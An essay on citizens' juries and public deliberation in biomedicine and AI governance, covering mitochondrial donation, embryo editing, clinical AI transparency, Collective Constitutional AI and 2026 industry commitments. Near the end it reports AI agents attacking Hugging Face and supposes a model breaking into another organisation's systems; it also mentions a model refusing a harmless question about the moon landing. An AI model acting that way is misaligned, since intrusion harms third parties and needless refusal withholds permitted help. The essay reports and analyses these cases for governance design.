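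The comparison also suggests that deliberation didn't reverse public opinion in this case, since people who had studied the subject leaned the same way as people who hadn't. The workshops were more useful for showing why people approved and what would change their minds. People approved mainly because parents could have healthy children who were genetically their own, and their support depended heavily on the risks and the success rate.

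The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Draft regulations on mitochondrial replacement techniques echo Council recommendations* quotes the HFEA's conclusion that there was general support for mitochondrial replacement if it was safe enough and clinics offered it under regulation. The HFEA sent ministers this conclusion with a scientific review of the techniques. This was a sensible division of labour, in which the public judged whether the aim was acceptable, scientists judged whether the techniques were safe, and Parliament decided.

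In June 2013, the Chief Medical Officer cited the public's support when she announced that the government would go ahead. After another consultation on the draft regulations, Parliament passed them on 24 February 2015, and Britain became the first country to permit the treatment. In 2025, doctors in Newcastle reported eight births.

Humphris-Bach says that the dialogue contributed directly to the change in the law. She worked for Sciencewise, the government programme that helped to pay for it, but the Chief Medical Officer's statement supports her. It is harder to know whether Parliament would have voted differently without the dialogue. Legislators had prepared for the change four years before the first workshop, and ministers continued despite hostile responses to the questionnaire. Some participants in the Cardiff workshop doubted that their views would make any difference.

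### A jury of patients on embryo editing

Editing the nuclear DNA of an embryo is more controversial. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV, and a Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison. Britain, like most countries, prohibits using edited embryos to start a pregnancy. In September 2022, 21 people met for four days near Cambridge to discuss whether the government should ever consider changing that law for serious genetic conditions.

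According to Wellcome Connecting Science's *Report of the UK Citizens Jury on Human Embryo Editing* (2022), every juror had a genetic condition or a close relative with one, so the jury was not a cross-section of the public. Genetic Alliance UK, a patients' charity, advertised for volunteers and found 95 eligible applicants. The organisers drew names at random within categories so that the jury would resemble the people who use genetic services, aiming for three-quarters women and half from ethnic minorities. They chose 24 people, but three Black British jurors with inherited blood disorders withdrew because of illness, and the organisers couldn't find similar replacements in time. Of the remaining 21 jurors, 13 were White British. Each juror received £800 and expenses.

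The jurors spent two days with ten expert witnesses and two expert leads. One bioethicist argued that doctors have a duty to relieve suffering and should start preparing now. Another argued that society should do more to accommodate disability instead of trying to eliminate it. The jurors also heard Christian and Muslim views, and a talk on whether the health service could afford the technology. They spent the other two days writing recommendations.

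The jurors voted 17 to 4 that the government should consider changing the law, and attached 15 recommendations. They said doctors should offer embryo editing only if there is no alternative, and only for conditions on an agreed list. They also said public health services should provide it, parents should be free to refuse it, and insurers shouldn't treat edited people differently. They opposed using it for enhancement. Some of the minority couldn't support embryo editing for now because they thought disabled people already face too much inequality.

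A poll could have produced the 17 to 4 split, but probably not the conditions jurors set. For example, jurors raised the question of how many generations of an edited person's descendants should have legal protection from discrimination, which they seem to have thought of by imagining life as one of those descendants.

In their independent evaluation, *UK Citizens' Jury on Human Embryo Editing Evaluation Report*, Curato, Parry and van Dijk (2023) describe jurors who reconsidered their opinions after hearing each other's stories. But they also saw jurors from ethnic minorities raise unequal access to health care without getting much response at the tables. One juror put a blue note on every flipchart recommendation that ignored diversity. The jury eventually agreed that equality should run through all the recommendations, mostly because a few people kept raising the issue.

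### Who writes the question

The jury's question was easy to say yes to, because jurors only had to decide whether there were "any circumstances" in which the government should "consider" a change. Someone who would allow editing for only one fatal disease, after another 30 years of research, could agree. GMWatch, which campaigns against genetic modification, points out that the organisers nevertheless announced a vote in favour of editing human embryos. Curato and colleagues write that all 21 jurors thought the government should consider debating a change, which is hard to reconcile with four votes against. They add that jurors' answers were spread along a scale from 0 to 10, which a short headline can't convey.

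The organisers also told the jurors to assume that editing would be perfectly accurate. This kept the discussion on ethics, where the jurors' opinions matter most, but it left out the risk of a permanent mistake, which is one of the main reasons to be careful. So the vote doesn't show whether they would accept editing that goes wrong once in 1,000 embryos.

Wellcome Connecting Science, which paid for and ran the jury, belongs to the same organisation as a large genome research institute. Of the oversight group's four members, one came from that institute, one came from the charity that recruited the jurors, and one was a former policy adviser who also appeared as a witness. There is no evidence that any of them tried to influence the result, and witnesses did argue against editing. But sceptics would have more reason to trust the process if some of the overseers had shared their doubts.

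Governments can also slant a question. *Government to seek public views on changing the law to find cures* (2012) announced the mitochondria consultation and described the discovery as potentially life-saving before the public had given any views. The techniques let a woman have a child without mitochondrial disease, but they don't cure anyone who is already ill. A title that said this might have led readers to consider different issues.

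### The scientists at Asilomar

Scientists can also settle such questions among themselves. In February 1975, about 140 people, nearly all of them scientists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide how to resume experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Biologists had paused these experiments the year before. In four days, they agreed to match the strictness of laboratory containment to the estimated risk of each type of experiment. They also wanted riskier work to use weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside a laboratory, and they postponed the most dangerous experiments. The US government based its 1976 guidelines largely on this scheme.

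A citizens' jury could hardly have designed those barriers, and the scientists acted before anyone was known to have been hurt. But most of the people who set the limits wanted to do the research. They also kept to laboratory safety and left aside biological weapons and whether anyone should alter human genes, the questions on which they had the least claim to speak for everybody.

The following year, Harvard planned a new laboratory for this research in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The city council halted the riskier experiments and appointed a board of residents to review them. After hearing from scientists on both sides for months, the board recommended in early 1977 that the work go ahead with some safeguards beyond the federal ones. It reached roughly the same conclusion as the experts, which is modest evidence that people without scientific training can handle a technical subject if they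 have enough time.

### What a Geneva panel wanted to know

Deliberation can also help decide how much a hospital should disclose about its use of AI. Ellertson and Sharp (2025), in *Challenges in Pursuing AI Transparency*, imagine a hospital that uses AI to choose its hand sanitiser supplier, and doubt that every bottle needs a label saying so. But they find no consensus on which uses of AI need a notice, and general principles such as respect for patients don't settle the question.

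Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI*, put the problem to a panel at Geneva University Hospitals. They began with 31 people and later added four, and between 20 and 29 attended each of six one-hour workshops. The sequence was:

1. Participants wrote down what they liked and disliked about AI and what they wanted to know about it, without any introduction to the subject.
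2. They sorted possible disclosures and safeguards into essential, useful and accessory, and the researchers kept 18.
3. For five medical uses of AI, they rated the risk from 1 to 5, and the least transparency they would accept from 1 to 10.
4. They heard a briefing of up to 20 minutes on how far anyone can explain an AI system's output, then did the ratings again.
5. They questioned lawyers about matters such as liability and consent.
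6. They voted on concrete ways to provide each kind of transparency.

In the second workshop, 84% called human review of an automated decision essential, more than for any other item. Explaining the factors behind a decision, documenting the training data and stating the model's confidence each got 68%, and independent audits got 52%. Only 4% thought it essential to know a system's environmental impact.

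The table shows the average ratings after the briefing, for all 18 items together and for three of them.

| What the AI does | All 18 items | Human review | Explaining the factors | Documenting training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informs a patient | 6.54 | 7.6 | 7.5 | 6.0 |
| Informs a clinician | 7.18 | 7.7 | 8.7 | 8.1 |
| Ranks patients (triage) | 7.44 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 7.5 |
| Proposes a diagnosis | 7.68 | 8.8 | 8.9 | 8.0 |
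| Recommends treatment | 7.71 | 8.2 | 8.7 | 8.6 |

Overall, the panel asked for more transparency as the software moved closer to the patient's treatment. This pattern is in line with the principle of proportionality, and the participants arrived at it unprompted. However, the last increase was tiny and individual ratings typically varied by 2 to 4 points around the average, so the exact order of triage, diagnosis and treatment may be due to chance.

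Participants thought triage was the riskiest use, which doesn't quite fit the claim in the paper's abstract that required transparency rose with perceived risk. Bjelogrlic and colleagues suggest that the panel was responding more to the consequences for the patient than to the immediate risk. The separate items suggest another possible explanation. Demand for human review, an explanation and access to a human contact was highest for triage, while demand for other things, such as documentation of the training data, kept rising towards treatment, a difference that a single transparency score hides. A patient in a queue needs somebody to correct a mistake within minutes, whereas a hospital buying software to recommend treatments has time to read about its training data.

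The technical briefing made almost no difference, moving the average rating for each use by at most 0.25 points. One short talk is a weak test of whether information changes people's minds, but the result suggests that the panel's demands didn't come from simple ignorance of the technology.

Most participants weren't ordinary members of the public. Of the original 31, only six were there as patients, carers or parents, and the rest were mainly health workers, other staff and medical students. They had also volunteered, so they may have been unusually interested in AI. Bjelogrlic and colleagues therefore recommend that other hospitals use their method rather than their numerical results.

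### Accuracy or an explanation

*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes two juries that had to give up accuracy to get more transparency, whereas the Geneva panel could ask for as much transparency as it liked. The organisers held the juries in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019, each with 18 people who met for five days. They chose the jurors from 451 applicants to resemble the population of England in age, sex, ethnicity, education, employment and comfort with automated decisions.

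After hearing witnesses, the 36 jurors considered four uses of AI. For each, they could choose a system that was less accurate than a human expert but gave a full explanation, one that was as accurate as the expert and gave a partial explanation, or one that was more accurate than the expert and gave no explanation. The table shows their votes.

| Preferred system | Diagnosing strokes | Matching donor kidneys | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
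|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least accurate, full explanation | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| As accurate as an expert, partial explanation | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| Most accurate, no explanation | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |

The jurors' reasons suggest that their choices depended on what a person could do with an explanation. A rejected job applicant can use one to improve her next application, and a suspect can use one to show that the software is biased. A stroke patient mainly needs the right treatment quickly. One group in Coventry compared receiving a kidney to winning the lottery, where "you just need to know that you won". The severity of a mistake can't explain the pattern, because a wrong stroke diagnosis can kill, yet no juror wanted the system with a full explanation in that case.

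The jurors' preference for accuracy in medicine is reasonable, but a system that is more accurate than experts on average can still be less accurate than they are for elderly patients. Bias was one of the main reasons jurors wanted explanations outside medicine. Preferring accuracy in medicine is easier to defend if an auditor checks the system's results for bias against particular groups of patients.

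The organisers invented the accuracy levels to make the choice clear, so a real hospital may face a much smaller trade-off, or none. The jurors also met more than three years before ChatGPT appeared, so people who now use chatbots every day might vote differently.

### Whether the findings conflict

The two studies seem at first to disagree. The Geneva panel rated explanations 8.9 out of 10 for software that proposes a diagnosis, while 31 of 36 British jurors chose a stroke system that gives no explanations.

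Part of the difference arises because nobody asked the Geneva panel how many more diagnostic errors it would accept in exchange for an explanation. A person can rate an explanation at 9 out of 10 and still give it up if keeping it would mean 50 more wrong diagnoses for every 1,000 patients. Transparency also had a broader meaning in Geneva, where it included human review, audits and information about the system's confidence. A hospital could provide all three for a stroke system that can't explain its answers, which would satisfy much of what both groups wanted.

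That doesn't remove the whole difference. When the British jurors rated the importance of an explanation separately, 25 of 36 said it was not very important or not at all important for a stroke diagnosis. In Geneva, 68% called explaining the factors essential, although they were judging AI in general. The most likely reason is that the two groups had different recipients in mind. The British question was about the person who receives the decision. Many of the Geneva participants were clinicians, who would have to decide whether to follow the software and might want to see what it had relied on. If that is right, a hospital should give the explanation to the doctor and offer the patient a human review. The two studies can't confirm this, because they also differ in country, date and method.

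### Small groups

Thirty-six jurors are too few to represent a country. In the British jury, 56% chose the middle system for recruitment, but even if the jurors had been a random sample, public support for that system could have been anywhere from about 39% to 72%. Jurors aren't a random sample, because they have to apply and be free for a week, and most of the British jurors answered an advertisement on a job website.

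The British study put two juries through the same programme separately, a useful check that most jury studies lack. The juries voted much alike on strokes, kidneys and criminal justice. On recruitment, the Manchester jury split equally between the three systems, while 14 of the 18 jurors in Coventry chose the middle one. If the organisers had held only the Coventry jury, they would have reported a clear public preference that the Manchester jury didn't share. Running a second jury roughly doubles the cost, but it is probably the best way to find out which conclusions depend on who served on the jury.

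Defenders of juries reply that juries are meant to collect reasons and conditions, not to count votes. That is a fair defence of the 15 recommendations on embryo editing, but it doesn't justify quoting the 17 to 4 result as if it came from a poll.

### Cost and influence

Each British juror received £525 including expenses, or £18,900 for all 36, and jurors' fees for the embryo jury came to £16,800. Organisers also have to pay for facilitators, recruitment, a venue and their own staff. The Geneva workshops took between 120 and 174 hours of participants' time in total, less than one full-time employee works in five weeks. A jury would be far too expensive for deciding whether to label hand sanitiser, but it costs little compared with a national policy on inherited disease.

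The benefits of this spending are much harder to estimate. Watermeyer and Rowe call the mitochondria project excellent value, but they base this on how highly the people involved thought of it and whether it met its aims. They admit that others could challenge the calculation. The government estimated the benefit of the regulations at £318 million over ten years. If the consultation made Parliament even one percentage point more likely to pass them, it was worth about £3.2 million on that estimate, but nobody knows whether it did. Delay is another drawback. The process took three years from the ministers' request to the vote, and some women who might have used the treatment will have become too old for it, although scientists needed part of that time to study its safety.

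The influence of public deliberation on policy seems to depend more on who asks for it than on how well people deliberate. The mitochondria workshops addressed a question from ministers who had the legal power to act on the answer. Britain's data protection regulator helped with the 2019 juries and drew on them for its guidance on explaining AI decisions. A research organisation initiated the embryo jury, and no minister was waiting for its verdict. According to Curato and colleagues, its members and expert speakers had modest expectations of changing policy. There is no sign that the law has changed. Involve, the charity that designed the British jury, reports that similar projects were under way or planned in at least eight other countries.

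A government could give public deliberation more influence by promising in advance to respond to each recommendation and explain any it rejects. But it would still choose the subject. Ministers have good reason to consult the public about laws they already want to change, and they can avoid holding a jury when they would rather not hear the answer.

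## Public deliberation on advanced AI

British ministers could act on what the public told them about mitochondrial donation because Parliament had given them the power to permit it. A few companies hold most of the power over advanced AI. They decide how their models behave, when to release them and how fast to build the next ones. Within the limits of a few recent laws, they also decide whether to consult anyone else first.

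### Which decisions suit a public body

*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that citizens' assemblies are well suited to saying what a society values and how much risk it will accept, and to judging afterwards whether an institution acted properly. They are badly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which takes speed and specialised knowledge and may involve information that is dangerous to share. The same division can be applied to five decisions about advanced AI.

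| Decision | What the public could judge | What experts or officials would have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable risk | How much danger is tolerable, and for what benefit | How likely the harm is |
| Model behaviour | Whether a chatbot should give political opinions | Whether training produced the intended behaviour |
| Release | What evidence a developer should need first | Whether a particular model meets the conditions |
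| Pace of development | Which benefits are worth delaying for more safety work | Whether companies are keeping to a slowdown |
| Disclosure rules | Who should hear about an incident, and how soon | Which details would help an attacker |

Model behaviour is the easiest of these to put to the public, because anyone can read two answers and say which is better. Acceptable risk is much harder. Suppose experts' estimates of the chance that a model causes a disaster range from 0.01% to 5%. A jury might accept a 0.1% chance, but that figure lies inside the experts' range, so it wouldn't settle whether to release the model. It would be more useful to ask the jury what a developer should have to do when experts disagree that much.

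### What differs from biomedicine

The mitochondria process took three years, and AI models change much faster. In 2025, OpenAI asked people to compare answers from its models, and it had changed its safety training by the time it published the results. A public judgment on a principle, such as when a chatbot should tell someone to go to hospital, will stay useful for longer than a judgment on one model.

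Secrecy is a bigger obstacle. The jurors who discussed embryo editing heard from scientists about published research, but a jury considering the release of a frontier model would need unpublished test results, which the developer controls. Jurors could sign confidentiality agreements, but then they couldn't fully explain their verdict to everyone else.

The effects of advanced AI also cross borders. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in February 2026, according to the political theorist Landemore in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. A jury in one country has no obvious standing to decide how ChatGPT should answer people in another, whereas a country can permit a fertility treatment in its own clinics without deciding for other countries.

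### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a "constitution", a list of principles that the model uses during training to choose between possible answers. In 2023, the company and a research group called the Collective Intelligence Project tested what would happen if the public wrote the list. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) describes the experiment.

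The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults to resemble the population in age, gender, income and region, leaving out people unfamiliar with generative AI. The participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and can add their own. Each had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding one. They wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers cut the list to 275 statements by removing duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything off-topic.

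Software then sorted the participants into two groups that tended to vote alike, and gave each statement a score:

consensus = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

Suppose 70% of participants are in group A and 30% are in group B, and 95% of group A but only 40% of group B agree with a statement. The statement would win a simple vote with 78.5% support. But its consensus score is 0.38, well below the cut-off of about 0.72, so it is left out of the constitution.

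*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. That is only partly fair, since either group could keep a principle out. But the formula protects only the groups that the software finds. If 5% of each group were blind, all of the blind participants could reject a statement that everyone else supported, and it would still score 0.9.

About half of the ideas in the public's constitution were also in Anthropic's. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The two models did equally well on language and mathematics tests, but the public's model showed less bias in all nine social categories tested. The public's model also explained why scientists think the moon landing was real when asked whether it was faked, while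 the other model refused to answer.

The participants voted alone, without discussion, so the exercise was closer to a poll than to a jury. Nobody asked them what the model should do when two principles conflict, which is where most of the hard cases are. The researchers also couldn't directly measure whether the model followed its constitution, and a year later *C3AI* (2025) noted that this still needed investigation. The researchers had removed a statement that the AI should report illegal activity, because a chatbot had no way to do so. Whether an AI should report it has since become a practical question, because some models can now send emails and use the internet.

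Anthropic said in 2024 that it had taken one principle, on disability rights, from this research for its Claude 3 models. In January 2026 it published a new constitution, which Landemore says a small internal team wrote with input from Claude and a few outside experts, but not from the public. In 2025, Anthropic used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries how they used AI and what they hoped for, but these users weren't choosing any rules.

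### OpenAI's grants and what followed

OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in democratic ways to decide how AI systems should behave. Nearly 1,000 teams applied. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that people recruited online tended to be more optimistic about AI than others, and that opinions often changed, sometimes from one day to the next. One team produced guidelines that each had over 72% support among Democrats, Republicans and independents, even on vaccines. But every session included a few people who thought it was always wrong to stop a chatbot from answering certain questions, and the majority outvoted them.

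OpenAI then formed a team to bring public input into its own models. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each read 5 to 20 prompts and ranked four possible answers to each. An AI model ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. The model's rankings matched people's about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories.

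OpenAI adopted some of the changes that these disagreements suggested, postponed others and rejected the rest. This gave the public some influence over a product with hundreds of millions of users, but only on questions raised by prompts that OpenAI's staff had chosen. The company was also less willing to change its more fundamental rules, and it didn't check with participants that the final changes were what they had meant. Participants judged each answer in isolation, so someone could approve of erotic writing without having to consider how to keep it from children. OpenAI lists most of these limits itself.

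The work has continued on a modest scale. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released data in *CoVal* on the reasons people give for preferring one answer to another, and OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is investing in public feedback. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values, including honesty and human agency. CNA's short news report, *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, doesn't mention a public consultation, but that is weak evidence that there wasn't one. Landemore, who advised the grant programme, thinks it never led to anything close to what a company with OpenAI's reach could do.

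Meta's experiments were closer to deliberation because participants talked to each other. In 2022, Meta brought nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries into small online groups to discuss harassment in virtual reality. It held two more forums in 2023 and 2024, each with over 1,000 people, on questions such as how transparent chatbots should be with users.

### Citizens' assemblies in 2025 and 2026

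Most of the recent assemblies have been run by organisers outside the AI companies and have had little power. In November 2025, the Swiss university EPFL and the University of Geneva brought together 40 randomly selected residents of French-speaking Switzerland. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) combines their 20 proposals with a survey of 734 people. The proposals focus on privacy, transparency and human control. The organisers offer the report to policymakers as a "compass", but policymakers are not obliged to follow it.

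Other projects have mainly produced calls for an assembly. University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a one-day event in spring 2026 for 99 stakeholders, who were not a random sample of the public. The resulting report recommends a permanent citizens' assembly on AI for the UK. In Ireland, which has much experience with assemblies, one of the 85 recommendations in a parliamentary committee's first report on AI was to hold one, according to Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens’ assembly on AI policy and ethics*. Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the committee repeated the recommendation in June 2026, when its vice chair was still urging the government to act.

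A campaign called Citizens' Track on AI wants community assemblies and a global assembly to feed into the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In July 2026 it published practical steps for doing this at the next dialogue.

### Using AI to help people deliberate

A million people can't talk around a table as a jury of 24 can. In 2024, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, published experiments in *Science* with a system designed to find common ground in writing. They named it the Habermas Machine after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how free and equal discussion can justify political decisions.

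The system worked with small groups of British participants on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each member first wrote an opinion in private. A language model used these opinions to draft many possible group statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts. A voting rule then picked the draft with the best predicted rankings. The members wrote criticisms of it, and the system produced a revised statement.

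The experiments had 5,734 participants in total. In one comparison, a member of the group also wrote a statement, and the others preferred the machine's version 56% of the time. That is a modest lead, since 50% would mean no preference, and the human writers weren't professional mediators. Members' opinions also tended to move closer together. The researchers found similar results in an online assembly of about 200 people chosen to resemble the British population.

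Group members never spoke to each other, so they had little chance to ask why someone held a view or how a policy had affected them. The system also didn't check facts, so a group could converge on a mistake. A statement can also win wide support by being vague. If four people want chatbots to answer medical questions freely and a fifth was once harmed by bad advice, all five might endorse "chatbots should give health information responsibly". The developer still wouldn't know how a chatbot should respond to a man with chest pain.

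Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* describes a trial on adult social care in the London borough of Camden. Over 1,200 residents answered an opening question online, and 41 of them, selected at random, then discussed it over three online sessions. Part of the conversation was audio-only, and several participants said they would have preferred video, which suggests that people lose something when they can't see each other.

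*Habermolt* (2026) describes a platform where each person's AI agent starts from that person's views and deliberates with other people's agents when the person is absent. Human attention then no longer limits deliberation, as it does with a mediator like the Habermas Machine. But using agents this way also removes much of the reason to deliberate, because people don't hear the good arguments presented to their agents.

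The model that summarises people's views may also distort them. Landemore cites an *Economist* comparison of 25 AI models with surveys of people in 88 countries. Some models were more secular or more individualist than any society surveyed. She suggests having several models debate the summary, which would leave a record of the positions they considered and dropped. A simpler check is to show the summary to a random sample of participants and ask whether it represents what they said. One of OpenAI's grant teams found that people still trusted a process that used AI if it also had human steps, such as a final vote.

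### How companies made the September 2026 commitments

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in AI capabilities. He promised independent evaluators continuing access to Anthropic's systems, much like an employee's. Within hours, OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed and made the same promise. Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, add that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had called on the US government to back an international slowdown.

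The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. The one-page text calls for internal controls, an internal team to test them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the results. Donald Trump and representatives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, others at the meeting, including the head of Microsoft, did not sign it. The Accord isn't legally enforceable, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

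There is no sign that an assembly, a consultation or a public comment period contributed to either the promises or the Accord, though public alarm about the attack on Hugging Face probably did. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, reports that nearly eight in ten Americans think it is urgent for the government to pursue AI regulation. But a company that sees this alarm still has little idea which safeguards would satisfy people.

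On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They get access to material such as unreleased models, training data and monitoring records. But according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), they can't read the company's internal messages, and if an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo's engagement lasts four months and Transluce's first one lasts six weeks. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

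OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for such evaluations, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. These terms are better than no access. Still, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying that the agreements support its commitments under the Accord, which asks for much less than Altman had promised. A citizens' jury could easily have understood the question of whether an evaluator should be free to talk to any employee who approaches her, and its answer would have given outsiders a standard to hold OpenAI to.

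Landemore and Tang want an assembly that represents the whole world to help set the pace of development. They compare the AI race to a stag hunt, in which hunters who cooperate can catch a stag, but each is tempted to settle for a hare if he thinks the others will leave. Suppose that a company gains 10 if everyone slows down, 0 if it slows down alone, and 6 if it races, whatever the others do. If *p* is the chance that the others slow down,

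value of slowing down = 10*p*

so the company should slow down only if *p* is above 60%. Trustworthy evidence about its rivals could therefore change its decision. Landemore and Tang argue that evaluators whom a company has engaged, and who judge it by its own thresholds, can't provide that assurance to a rival government. They want a witness that is independent of both companies and governments.

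The argument depends on the numbers, since a company that values winning the race at 12 will race even if it is certain the others would slow down. An assembly of ordinary people also can't inspect a data centre, so it would have to rely on inspectors whom both the US and Chinese governments were willing to admit.

### Participation for show

A company can hold a consultation, publicise it and then do what it had already planned. Suppose an assembly makes 20 recommendations, 15 of which the company was going to adopt anyway. If the company adopts those and rejects the other five, it can announce that it has accepted 75% of the public's advice and look democratic, even though the assembly changed none of its decisions.

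In *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, Salvaggio (2026) notes that OpenAI proposed audits, incident reporting and "mechanisms for public input" in April 2026, after lobbying against SB 1047, a Californian bill that contained similar ideas. Salvaggio allows that the company may have objected to state-level regulation or to the bill's details. In the same month, Altman wrote that democratic processes should shape decisions about AI, but The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* says it is unclear how this would work in practice.

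Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga (2025), in *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems*, argue that transparency is meaningful only if people can act on what they learn. Participation needs a similar test of whether it could have led to a decision the sponsor didn't already want. A sponsor could make this easy to check by publishing its plans before the assembly meets, much as medical researchers register a trial's main outcome before seeing the results. It could also promise to answer every recommendation by a fixed date. In the example, outsiders would then see that the 15 accepted recommendations were already in the plan, and could read why the company rejected the other five.

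A company with a duty to respond can still refuse. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes to make refusal expensive. A council of 100 randomly selected Americans would train for three months, then serve for two years and choose three constitutions for AI models from a list of candidates. A company that adopted none of the three could still sell its models to the public, but could not supply them under federal contracts that require one. This would give the council leverage over companies that want government business. The council would have less influence over the candidate constitutions, because it could not draft them and experts from government and industry would compile its training materials.

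### Decisions that can't wait for a jury

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face over three days in July, which was too little time to recruit a jury. The essay on AI assemblies therefore proposes that an assembly agree in advance on limits to what officials may do in an emergency, and review afterwards whether they kept to them.

For example, an assembly might decide in March that if a model breaks into another organisation's systems, the regulator may halt similar tests for up to 14 days, and the developer must tell the victim within 24 hours. If this happened in July, officials could use that power at once. In September, the assembly could ask why they had waited three days, or whether 14 days had been too long. But the assembly can set good limits only for emergencies that somebody has imagined. For other emergencies, officials would need a general power to act for a short time, with a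 review soon afterwards.

A standing panel could do that review faster than a new jury because its members would already know the subject. But lobbyists would have two years to get to know its 100 named members, whereas the embryo jury met for four days. Replacing half of the members each year would reduce this problem but would require more training.

Because time is short, Landemore proposes starting with a rough result and improving it. AI companies would use their chatbots to consult people around the world and produce a draft constitution within months. People would then correct the draft in online discussions, and national assemblies and finally a global one could amend or replace it. She accepts that the first draft would have limited legitimacy. It could also be the only draft, since a company that already has a document it can present as the public's has little reason to pay for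 the slower stages.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* questions the emphasis on randomly selected assemblies and favors studying the lasting publics on which democracy depends. An assembly usually disbands after delivering its report, so nobody is responsible for objecting if a company ignores it. A trade union or a patients' charity will still exist the following year, and can campaign, sue or talk to legislators. Such groups speak only for their members, but they could take up an assembly's recommendations and press the company for a response.
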